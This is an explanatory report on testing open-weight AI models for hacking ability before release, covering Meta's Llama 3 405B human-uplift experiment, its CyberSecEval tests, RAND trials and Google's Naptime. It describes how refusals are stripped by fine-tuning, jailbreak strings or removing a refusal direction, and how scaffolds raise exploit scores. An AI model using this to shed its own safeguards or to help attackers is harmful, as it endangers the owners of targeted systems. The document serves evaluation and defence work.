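# Testing open-weight AI models for hacking ability before release

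## What is tested, and why the moment of release matters

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine what it produces from a given input. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending text to a service run by its developer or a licensed host and getting text back, without ever holding the weights. People often call open-weight models "open source", though most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. By September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. They included Z.AI's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

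A model that can read and write software can also look for flaws in it. Defenders want to find those flaws to repair them, and attackers want to find them to break in. Developers and governments therefore test new models for hacking ability. With an open-weight model, their one real chance to act on the result is before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

### What a developer gives up

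A developer that offers its model only as a service can see how people use it. It can filter out requests for attack code, or the code itself, and close the account of a customer who is probing someone else's network. It can repair safeguards when users find a way past them, and as a last resort it can switch the model off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that developers permanently lose all of these options once the weights are released. They can ship a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it out.

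In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the company had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

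Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies people have already made. Some developers also bypass hosting sites. In its 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

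A model's size partly limits who can misuse it. Some open-weight models run on a personal device, but the largest need a great deal of computing power and expertise to run and retrain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, concludes that the risk of misuse of the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. It adds, however, that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and post the altered copy, which people with far less skill can then download.

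The benefits of open-weight models also come from the developer's loss of control. A hospital or a bank can run a model on its own machines and send no data to the developer. Users can adapt the model to a minority language or a narrow professional task, they pay only for the computing, and no provider can change or retire the model they rely on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Security teams can inspect a model, adapt it and use it to look for flaws in their own systems without depending on a handful of suppliers. If a test leads a developer to withhold a model, users lose these benefits, including the security teams who would have used it for defence.

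### Can it hack, does it help, does it refuse?

Tests of a model's hacking ability measure at least three different things, though people often speak of a single "cyber score". A model can do well on one and badly on another.

To find out whether a model can hack, a tester gives it a target and sees how far it gets. The usual small target is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. Scoring is easy because the string is either right or wrong. A cyber range is a larger target, a simulated network in which the model must chain many steps into a complete attack. A language model on its own only produces text, so both tests need a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, see the results and continue.

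The result also depends on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, retries or training to get the most out of a model. A low score after little elicitation shows only that the model failed in that set-up. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep trying for as long as they like, and may get more out of the model with a better scaffold or another week of training. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a capable stranger could get it to do, rather than by how it behaves as shipped. One way to estimate this is malicious fine-tuning, in which testers train the model further to remove refusals or raise dangerous skills, as a determined attacker might. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, lists such tests among its priorities.

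To find out whether a model helps people hack, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already have, such as a search engine. This requires human participants, some working with the model and some without. A model's own test score may not predict its uplift. A model could solve a challenge alone and still be of little use to a beginner who can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one. A competent attacker could also save a day's work on a script by using a model that fails every cyber range.

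Refusal tests are the simplest. The tester sends the model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. This measures the model's willingness to comply, which is the easiest of these properties to change in an open-weight model.

Suppose a developer sends its new model 100 requests for working attack code, the model refuses 98, and the developer publishes the weights. A week later, a stranger trains the model on a few hundred examples of compliant answers and posts the result online. The altered copy refuses only three of the same 100 requests. The original score of 98 doesn't measure whether the code it writes is any good. If the code works, the release has given attackers a useful tool. If the code is useless, the release has added very little, and would have added very little even if the original model had refused nothing.

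Refusals are easy to remove because they are a shallow part of a model's behaviour. Thinking Machines Lab, the developer of the open-weight Inkling models, listed some of the known weaknesses in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Researchers have found strings of text that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. They have also switched refusal off by removing a single direction in a model's internal activity, and found that refusal depends largely on the first few words of a reply. The company concluded that nobody should count on refusals as a lasting safeguard in an open-weight release.

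Refusals do have some value. In 2025 AISI made a similar case for removable safeguards in general, because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give other developers something to build on. Many users will never remove a model's safeguards. A high refusal rate is evidence about how the model will behave for those users, but a hacking test is mostly about the users who will remove them. Refusals can also spoil a capability test, because a model that declines a CTF challenge gets the same zero as a model that can't solve it. To measure skill, a tester first has to stop the model from refusing.

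### What a result can still change

A pre-release test is one completed before the weights are public, even if the developer already offers the model as a service. This distinction matters because some developers release in stages. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and opened a paid interface, and finally published the full weights.

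Testing during development gives the developer the most options, because it can still change the training data, train the model differently or drop the plan to publish. Changing the data is attractive because no later user can restore a skill that the model never learned. This may be hard to do for hacking, since attack and defence rely on much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so entangled with useful ones. Later training may also add skills that were not there to be found in an early test. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes.

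When a model is running as a public service but its weights are still private, the model is largely fixed, but the developer can still delay publishing the weights, give access only to approved users, or never publish them. The developer can also watch what real customers try to do, which laboratory tests don't show. Tests run through the public service can mislead, however, because they measure the model together with its filters and account rules, and people who download the weights can run the model without those protections.

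Testing a model after its weights are released can't change the copies already made. The results can still help defenders know what to expect, help organisations decide whether to use the model, and inform the decision about the next one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek models after their weights were already public.

NTIA observed that most research on what open-weight models can do uses models that are already out, so it offers little help in predicting the effects of the next release. Evidence strong enough to justify holding a model back might therefore arrive only when it is too late to do so. Testing before release can avoid this problem, but only if a bad enough result can stop the release. Tse and colleagues try to provide for this with three zones, which lead to full release, restricted or staged release, and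 suspension.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Two standards are used to judge whether a model is too risky to release, and the same test score can be acceptable under one but not the other. One is marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what available models and tools already allow. The other is absolute risk, which is the total harm that a model could enable, whatever else is available.

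Suppose a new open-weight model solves 60 of 100 practice break-ins, and the best open-weight model already public solves 58. The release looks harmless by the marginal standard, since attackers gain almost nothing beyond what they can already download. But if the developer had decided in advance that any model solving more than 50 was too dangerous to release, it should keep the weights private by that standard.

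The marginal standard is appealing because, if an equally capable model is already available, withholding this one denies people its benefits and protects hardly anyone. Thinking Machines published its Inkling models on this reasoning, though it also asked whether they would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. But small increases can add up: five releases that each add two successes would take publicly available models from 50 solved break-ins to 60. An earlier survey of the field, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called this a "boiling frog" scenario and argued that companies and regulators must first set a level of tolerable risk and then measure each addition against it. NTIA adopted the marginal standard for its own analysis but warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation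 Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) set out an early version of the marginal approach and acknowledged that it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, so it can't settle a release decision alone.

An absolute limit on hacking ability has its own weakness. Once one developer has published a model that exceeds the limit, withholding the next such model prevents much less harm.

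The assessment also depends on which models the new one is compared with. An attacker who wants to avoid the monitoring and account bans that come with closed models will care more about which models can be downloaded. An open-weight model that solves 60 of the 100 break-ins could therefore matter to that attacker, even if its developer could say it adds nothing because the best closed model solves 85. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models, which has been narrowing, as time for defenders to prepare.

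Release also helps some groups more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that a group finds a substitute for a withheld model at a steady rate λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the model's usefulness that immediate release would add for that group at that date. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, release adds about 39% of the model's usefulness for those attackers and about 50% for defenders. An opportunist with no other source gains nearly all of it. Withholding may therefore hold back defenders more than the most capable attackers, while still keeping the model from many casual attackers. The rates are assumptions, and Commey doesn't take the result as a case for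 release in general, but it shows why estimates of "marginal risk" should specify which group they apply to.

Neither standard turns a test score into an amount of harm. Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model, caused alarm in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software flaws. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that even an open-weight Mythos would have sped up attacks without a sudden jump in risk. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that October, he largely stood by this claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted to being nervous. He reasoned partly that finding a way to exploit a flaw is only one step in an attack, and other things have to go right for the attacker before anyone is harmed.

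The published evidence on hacking with open-weight models comes from developers, government institutes and investigators of real attacks. Meta studied people hacking with the help of Llama 3 405B and also ran automated tests. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models as an attacker might, and Moonshot AI tried filtering the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI and AISI have tested models on benchmarks and in simulated networks, and investigators have recorded which models real attackers use.

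## Meta's experiment on people hacking with Llama 3 405B

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3 405B, the largest model in its open-weight Llama 3 family. Before the release, Meta had 62 of its employees attack practice computer systems, first without the model and then with its help. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model gave them no statistically significant uplift over search engines. The paper also covers automated tests of the model's skill at phishing, exploiting software flaws and attacking a network on its own. The paper came out on the day of the launch, so outsiders could read about the experiment only once the weights were public.

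*Hacking with AI* (2024), from DFRLab, a research lab at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, describes an experiment from June 2023. People with varying amounts of hacking experience played cyber war games using either search engines or ChatGPT, which ran on closed models. Meta later asked a similar question about Llama 3 405B, whose weights it was about to release.

### An hour alone, then an hour with the model

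Half of the volunteers were experts in offensive security, which means breaking into systems, usually to find weaknesses before criminals do. The other half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Wan and colleagues call them novices, though they knew far more about computers than most people.

Each participant first spent an hour attacking a practice system on Hack The Box, a service that hosts hacking exercises. They could search the internet but couldn't use a language model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, again with internet access, and the researchers encouraged them to ask Llama 3 405B for help.

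Participants got help from the model through a chat window. One participant asked about weaknesses in an HP JetDirect printer and about port 161, one of the numbered channels through which programs receive network traffic. The model took 37 seconds to write a list that included default passwords and a poorly protected management protocol. The participant still had to choose a suggestion, type the commands and interpret the results.

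The researchers divided an attack into four phases. In network reconnaissance, the attacker finds the machines on the network and which of their programs accept connections. Vulnerability identification means finding a flaw in one of those programs. In exploitation, the attacker uses the flaw to get into the machine, often with only the limited rights of an ordinary account. In privilege escalation, the attacker goes from those rights to administrator control of the machine.

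Wan and colleagues measured how many phases each person completed and how long each phase took. They counted partial progress, so someone who found a flaw but couldn't exploit it had completed two of the four phases. None of the novices completed every phase in either hour, so counting only finished attacks would have shown no difference between their hour with the model and their hour without it.

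### Novices sped up and experts barely changed

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases on average and took about 9 minutes and 12 seconds less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases on average and took 1 minute and 44 seconds less per phase. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant.

Wan and colleagues don't specify whether "22% more phases" means a relative increase or a rise of 22 percentage points. The phrase would normally mean a relative increase, but they don't give the counts needed to check. If novices had completed 40% of the phases without the model, a relative increase would bring them to about 49%, and a rise of 22 points to 62%.

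Wan and colleagues gave little weight to the time saved, though it looks large for a one-hour session, because the novices seemed to gain on phases that wouldn't have taken them much longer without the model. Novices also reported less mental effort and felt they learned faster. The experts' comments were more mixed. One found the model good at weighing possible next steps but poor at naming a specific exploit to try, and another complained that it wasted time by offering more help than the task needed.

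### The second hour differed in other ways

All participants worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second, so some of what they learned from the first attack would have carried over. If practice alone would have led novices to complete 10% more phases, the model accounts for only about half of their 22% gain. Experts had the same practice and still completed slightly fewer phases in the second hour, so the model may have slowed them down a little.

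Other differences could have hidden a benefit from the model. Wan and colleagues note that some sessions ran into participants' scheduled meetings, which put more time pressure on the second hour. Some participants were also reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted a complete record for the observers. The two challenges were similarly difficult, but if the second was slightly harder, that would also have made the model seem less helpful. Nobody can tell from the results which of these effects was larger.

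Meta could have separated most of them without recruiting anyone else. Half of the participants could have used the model in the first hour and half in the second, with each challenge attempted equally often with and without it. Practice and fatigue would then have affected the two conditions about equally. People who used the model first might still have remembered its advice when working alone, but Meta could have checked for this by comparing the two groups.

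The choice of participants and setting also limits how far the result applies to real attackers. The participants were Meta employees who volunteered for an hour, and little depended on whether they succeeded. A criminal could spend weeks on a target and learn how to get better answers from the model. Technical employees at a large software company also don't represent beginners who have never used a command line. Those beginners might gain more from the model's explanations, or be unable to follow them.

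Elicitation was also light, since the model had no scaffold and could only answer questions. Participants used the model without Meta's separate safety filter, as an attacker could. For their phishing test, Wan and colleagues also used a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes the model refuse. They don't mention using that version in the experiment with people, so refusals may have held some participants back.

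### What 31 people in each group could detect

A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A result can miss this threshold because the model has no effect, or because the study is too small to distinguish a real effect from ordinary variation between people. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

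For the 31 novices, the relevant quantity is how much each person's result changed between the two hours. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely they vary from person to person. The average of 31 changes then has a standard error of σ/√31. To count as significant, the average must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. The smallest effect the study could reliably detect was therefore

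(1.96 + 0.84) / √31 ≈ 0.50

standard deviations, or about 0.52 after a correction for the small sample. The same figure applies to the 31 experts.

Wan and colleagues report averages without standard deviations, so estimating the gain in phases that the study could detect requires assumptions. If novices completed an average of 1.5 phases alone and their individual changes had a standard deviation of one phase, the study could reliably detect an average gain of about half a phase, or roughly 35%. Under these assumptions, it would have missed a real improvement of 22%, or a third of a phase, more than half the time. Detecting that improvement with 80% power would have taken about 74 novices.

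Under the same assumptions, an observed gain of 22% would have a 95% confidence interval from about −2% to +46%. The data would be compatible with a model that didn't help at all or with one that let novices get almost 50% further, so "no significant uplift" doesn't mean "no uplift". To show that uplift is negligible, researchers have to decide in advance how much would matter, then show that the whole interval lies below that threshold. Wan and colleagues report no such threshold for this experiment.

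The experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a very large effect, such as an improvement of a full standard deviation in the average novice's result. But a few people can gain a lot without changing the average much. If three of the 31 novices had each completed two more phases and the others had not changed, the average would have risen by only about a fifth of a phase. The study couldn't have distinguished that increase from chance, but a similar share of everyone who downloads a model could be a lot of people.

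Splitting the 31 novices into one group with the model and one without would have removed the order effect but made the power problem worse, because Meta could then have reliably detected only a difference between the groups of about one standard deviation or more. Comparing people with themselves was a sensible use of a small sample, and Meta could have varied the order of the two conditions without losing that advantage.

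### Meta's case for its conclusion

Wan and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In summarizing the experiment's limitations, they mention the high variation in participants' success and possible confounding factors, and concede that "only large effect sizes can be detected". They list the practice effect, time pressure and the reluctance to interrupt the model as reasons the two hours might differ.

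Wan and colleagues argue that the risk is low because any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". No novice completed an attack even with the model, the novices' faster progress came in phases they would soon have finished anyway, and experts performed about the same with or without it. The experts complained that the model was weak at choosing specific exploits, which suggests that novices gained little because it was least useful at the step where they most needed help.

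That is a fair description of what they saw, but elsewhere in the paper they call the uplift for both groups "negligible", which the experiment was too small to establish. The experiment showed that an hour of chatting with Llama 3 405B did not turn technical employees into competent attackers, and that a large average benefit in that setting was unlikely. Meta still recommended that companies hosting the model use its safety filter to block requests for help with attacks.

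The result also bears on marginal risk, because attackers in 2024 already had search engines. If the model helped them little beyond that, releasing it did little to expand what they could do. Comparing the model with search engines was therefore right for Meta's decision, though the estimate was imprecise and could go out of date as scaffolds improved.

### Later trials with chatbots

The largest later trial avoided the order problem by giving AI to one group and not the other. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran it for the research organisation RAND at AISI's request between September 2025 and January 2026, and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They randomly assigned 157 people to attempt three complete attacks with or without AI. The models were all closed and included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1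 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of the estimated uplift was again not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more technical participants. Novices benefited most on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as a mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either.

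RAND's trial had more than twice as many participants as Meta's, but its sample was still small for the effects it was looking for. If AI raised the share of novices who can complete an attack from 20% to 38%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 96 novices in each group. The trial had only about 78 people in each group, and they were of all skill levels. Novices in both studies did somewhat better with AI, but neither study could rule out chance. Two inconclusive results in the same direction are weak evidence that AI modestly helps beginners, and they don't show that it has no benefit.

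Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get past a refusal. These refusals slowed them down, so the trial may underestimate the uplift from an equally capable open-weight model with its refusals removed.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in which the same RAND team gave the challenges to Anthropic's models in a scaffold called Claude Code. The human participants had worked with chatbots for up to eight hours. With newer models and simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

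That retest changed both the model and the scaffold, so it can't show how much each contributed. But it shows how quickly a finding about people using a chatbot can become outdated. The people in RAND's trial had to understand the model's advice well enough to act on it, while a novice with Claude Code only had to install it and state a goal. Anyone testing an open-weight model before release has to consider novices using agents like Claude Code, even if the only scaffold available on release day is a chat window.

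Human skill still mattered in some settings. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, observed 41 players in a 24-hour university CTF contest who had an AI assistant offering both open and commercial models. They found that vague prompts and missing context often held players back more than limits in the model's reasoning did. Some players with little or no CTF knowledge used the assistant to learn what they needed, and solved challenges they couldn't have solved otherwise. The best autonomous agent, running on a Claude model, earned enough points to place second among the human teams, for about $96. But the study had no group without AI, so it can't measure uplift.

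A much larger contest did include teams without AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event on Hack The Box in which 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. The organisers didn't assign teams at random, and those using AI agents may have been more skilled or better prepared to begin with, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

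The benefit may also vary with the task. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a summary from the French research institute EURECOM, describes a study of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Novices with AI help reached an expert's level of understanding. Looking for vulnerabilities was the worst use of the AI, because false alarms hurt both trust and performance. Understanding a program is only part of an attack, and Meta's experts also found the model better at general guidance than at picking a working exploit.

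### A large effect with an open-weight agent

The clearest evidence of uplift from an open-weight model came in November 2026. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission and report what they find. The researchers matched them into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair access to AI. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated company network.

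The participants with AI used Claude Code running the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Yu and colleagues chose this model partly because it could help with authorised attacks without frequent interruptions for safety reasons. They scored participants by the number and severity of the security weaknesses each demonstrated.

Participants with AI averaged 65.95 points and demonstrated an average of 15.3 weaknesses, compared with 26.75 points and 5.6 weaknesses for those without it. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI did better on both measures. If AI made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 2 would be about 4 in 10,000. The effect was much larger than in Meta's experiment, which is why 40 people could produce a clear result when Meta's 62 could not.

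People with AI also got further into the simulated company, which had a few machines facing the internet and several internal networks behind them. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI demonstrated a weakness on an internal machine, compared with three of the 20 without it. When Yu and colleagues ran the same AI set-up once without a person, it scored 76 points but never got into the internal networks. Testing the model alone would have shown its skill at finding weaknesses, but not how much further people could get with it.

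AI didn't help everyone equally. A participant working without it got the highest individual score, 158. The experts who checked the reports rejected about a quarter of the weaknesses claimed by participants with AI, because the claims lacked evidence or repeated other findings. The published scores count only the weaknesses the experts accepted.

These results don't show that Meta was wrong about Llama 3 405B, because Yu and colleagues tested a model released two years later, with a scaffold that could act by itself, over eight hours instead of one. Their participants also differed from Meta's. Only one person in each group was at the lowest of four experience levels, and even that level required practical penetration-testing work. The study provides strong evidence that, in one simulated network, an open-weight agent can help people who already know how to hack. It has no data on true beginners,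 the group for whom Meta and RAND saw hints of a benefit.

Yu and colleagues also ran their test after release, using the public version of the model, which DeepSeek (2026) had announced on 10 September. The other later studies used closed models, or offered open models without testing them before release. US government evaluators tested DeepSeek's and other Chinese models without human participants. Of these experiments, only Meta's measured, before the weights were released, how much an open-weight model helped people hack.

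Paying participants need not make such a study expensive. Yu and colleagues paid 40 participants 1,000 yuan (about $150) each, or roughly $6,000 in total. Checking the results was harder, because experts had to examine 550 claimed weaknesses against recordings and other evidence. A developer would have to fit that work between finishing a model and publishing it, and would need a version close enough to the final one for the results to apply.

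## Meta's automated tests of Llama 3

Meta also tested Llama 3 405B without human hackers. The model tried to talk a simulated victim into a security mistake, attack a Windows server on its own, and exploit flaws in short practice programs. Software ran these tests and did most of the scoring, so Meta could give other models the same tests and compare the results.

The tests belong to CyberSecEval, a suite that Meta publishes for anyone to run. The first version, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), measured how often models wrote insecure code and how often they agreed to help with cyberattacks. On average, the seven models tested complied with 53% of requests for such help. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added the practice programs, which measure skill rather than willingness. For version 3, Wan and colleagues added the phishing and autonomous attack tests and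 applied them to Llama 3. The suite also covers risks to people who build applications on a model, such as hidden instructions in a web page that hijack the application.

### Phishing a simulated victim

In spear phishing, an attacker writes to a particular person, using details about them, to get them to do something unsafe. For Meta's test, a language model first generated a victim with a job, interests, a location and a cultural background. A model then played the victim in a conversation with the model under test, which tried to build trust and persuade the victim to install malware or reveal company secrets. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main technical paper on the model family, Llama 3 70B both played the victim and judged the attempt.

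Wan and colleagues ran 250 conversations for each model. They used versions of Llama 3 without refusal training and compared them with the closed GPT-4 Turbo and two open-weight models, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral 8x22B. To check the judge, four people rated ten conversations from each of the five models without knowing which model had produced each one. The scale ran from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and a 3 meant a moderate ability to build rapport and somewhat convincing arguments. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 1.53.

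The judge's scores and the human scores had a correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). Wan and colleagues don't say whether they calculated this from the 50 individual conversations or from the five models' averages. With 50 conversations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.81 to 0.94. With five averages, it would run from about 0.04 to 0.99, which is too wide to be very informative. The people and the judge were reading the same transcripts, so their agreement is evidence that the judge could grade persuasive writing, but not that the simulated victim behaved like a person.

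The choice of victim and judge may have affected the results. The judge counted 24% of Llama 3 70B's attempts as successful, but only 14% of the much larger 405B's. If each model had 250 conversations, a gap that large would occur by chance only about four times in 1,000. The larger model may have been worse at this, or the 70B, which was also the victim and judge in its own conversations, may have responded more favorably to its own way of arguing. Meta could have checked by having a different model play the victim.

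Unlike the simulation, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) measured how real people responded to phishing emails. Each of 101 people received one of four kinds of email. Arbitrary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human involvement. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true gap between the fully automated and expert emails could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The difference between the arbitrary emails and the other three kinds is much too large to be due to chance.

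These click rates aren't comparable with Meta's success rates, because clicking a link in one email is a smaller step than installing malware after a conversation. But the study also had human experts attack the same kind of target, so its AI result can be compared with theirs, while Meta's 2.62 out of 5 can be compared only with the scores of other models in the test. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims give only approximate results, but defend them as fast, cheap and standardised.

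Those advantages matter in the weeks before a release. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, a 2026 adaptation of a later version of the suite, hosted on a UK government site, estimates that a full run without the autonomous attack test would cost about $29 to $213 per model. A developer could afford to repeat the phishing test with several victims and judges.

### Attacking a Windows server alone

For the autonomous test, Wan and colleagues gave each model control of a Linux machine with security tools and told it to act as an expert attacker. A simple scaffold ran each command the model wrote and sent back the output, for 100 rounds. The target was a single Windows server that the researchers had deliberately left open to attack. They also gave each model a short list of leaked passwords, one of which worked on the server.

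Of the 85 runs the paper reports, 23 were of Llama 3 405B, 20 of Llama 3.1 70B, 22 of GPT-4 Turbo and 20 of Qwen 2 72B. The passage is about "the model", so it is easy to assume that all 85 were of Llama 3 405B.

Llama 3 405B efficiently found running services and open ports. It sometimes identified a weakness, but every attempt at exploitation failed, and it showed no ability to keep access to the server or do damage there. Wan and colleagues also scored the transcripts against a list of smaller tasks based on what ransomware groups do, sorted into three levels of sophistication. No model completed a task at the highest level. Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo each completed several tasks at the middle level over multiple runs.

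Zero successes in 23 runs can't, on its own, rule out a success rate of up to about 12%. A model that succeeded 5% of the time would fail all 23 runs in nearly a third of such experiments, and someone who ran it 100 times would almost certainly get in at least once. The true rate was probably well below 12%, because the model was failing to put together a working exploit at all, rather than getting close and running out of rounds.

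Language models also graded these transcripts, and Wan and colleagues found that one judge had credited the models with things they hadn't done. Such errors would have made the models look more capable than they were, so they don't undermine the finding that the models failed. A bigger problem is that Wan and colleagues concluded from this failure that attackers were unlikely to succeed in deploying autonomous agents based on Llama 3. This is a prediction about what other people could build with the model, based on tests of a single target with three similar prompts and a basic loop.

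### Exploiting practice programs

The practice programs come from Bhatt and colleagues. Each is about 100 lines long and contains a planted flaw. The model reads the code and has to supply an input that triggers the flaw. A generator writes most of the programs at random, so a model can't have memorised the answers from its training data. The generator also produces a working solution for each program it writes, so every generated challenge is solvable.

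The programs vary a lot in how much they resemble hacking. Some are closer to logic puzzles, in which the model must find a string that meets a list of conditions. Others involve database queries or errors in how a program handles memory. Some of the tests give partial credit. When Bhatt and colleagues first ran them in spring 2024, most models scored zero on the database challenges and on buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. The researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

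Llama 3 405B then got the best score of any model Meta tried. It beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22% according to the body of Wan and colleagues' paper and by 23% according to its summary. The paper leaves unclear whether this lead is relative or in percentage points, and which kinds of program produced it. A model could score higher by solving more string puzzles without getting better at memory errors, and only the memory errors would matter much to an attacker.

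Wan and colleagues called the result incremental progress rather than a breakthrough, and acknowledged the limits of testing on toy programs. In real software, much of the work is finding where to look among many thousands of lines. A month later, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) published *Cybench*, a harder set of 40 tasks taken from professional CTF competitions.

### What Google's tools did to the same tests

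The main objection to these tests is weak elicitation. In the exploitation tests, Meta prompted the model without worked examples or tools and took its answer. The autonomous test had a scaffold, but it didn't use known prompting methods for getting a model to plan or check its work. Meta did no fine-tuning for hacking in either test. Wan and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that attackers who invested more in prompts, training or agent software might do better.

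In June 2024, a month before Llama 3 405B came out, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, described a system called Naptime. They had noticed that Meta's exploitation prompt required a bare answer in a fixed format, so the model couldn't write out any reasoning first. Human researchers instead form a guess, try it, look at what happened and try again.

Naptime let a model do the same by browsing the code, running Python scripts for calculations, and watching the program in a debugger. The system made several independent attempts at each problem, each up to 16 steps long, and checked automatically whether any had worked. Repeated attempts are a fair part of the test, because an attacker with an automatic check can discard 19 failed attempts and use the one that worked.

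On the buffer overflow tests, the top score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. On a harder set of memory errors, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Part of the second gain came from a much easier solution that Meta had unintentionally left in some of the generated programs. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

Their results for GPT-4 Turbo also separate the effect of the tools from the effect of trying 20 times:

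| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory errors | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory errors, easy solution removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

In the two lower rows, the scores for Meta's prompt come from tests with an error detector that Google added to make crashes easier to confirm. On buffer overflows, most of the improvement came from the tools. On the harder tests, neither tools nor retries helped much alone, but together they roughly doubled the score.

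Small changes to the prompt could matter as much as elaborate software. Meta did not state in its prompt for the buffer overflow tests that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

Glazunov and Brand tested only GPT and Gemini models, so their results don't show how Llama 3 405B would have done with Naptime. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved on the buffer overflow tests, and smaller models struggled to chain the tools together. Still, Llama 3 405B had outscored GPT-4 Turbo with Meta's simple prompt, so a large gain was at least plausible. Wan and colleagues cited Naptime and left such methods to future work, but anyone who downloaded the weights could build a similar system.

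Glazunov and Brand thought these tools needed substantial progress before they would matter in the daily work of security researchers. By November 2024, a successor called Big Sleep, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite, as Willison noted in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. In the June tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 0.01 on buffer overflows with a single attempt at Meta's prompt.

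### Were comparable models already public?

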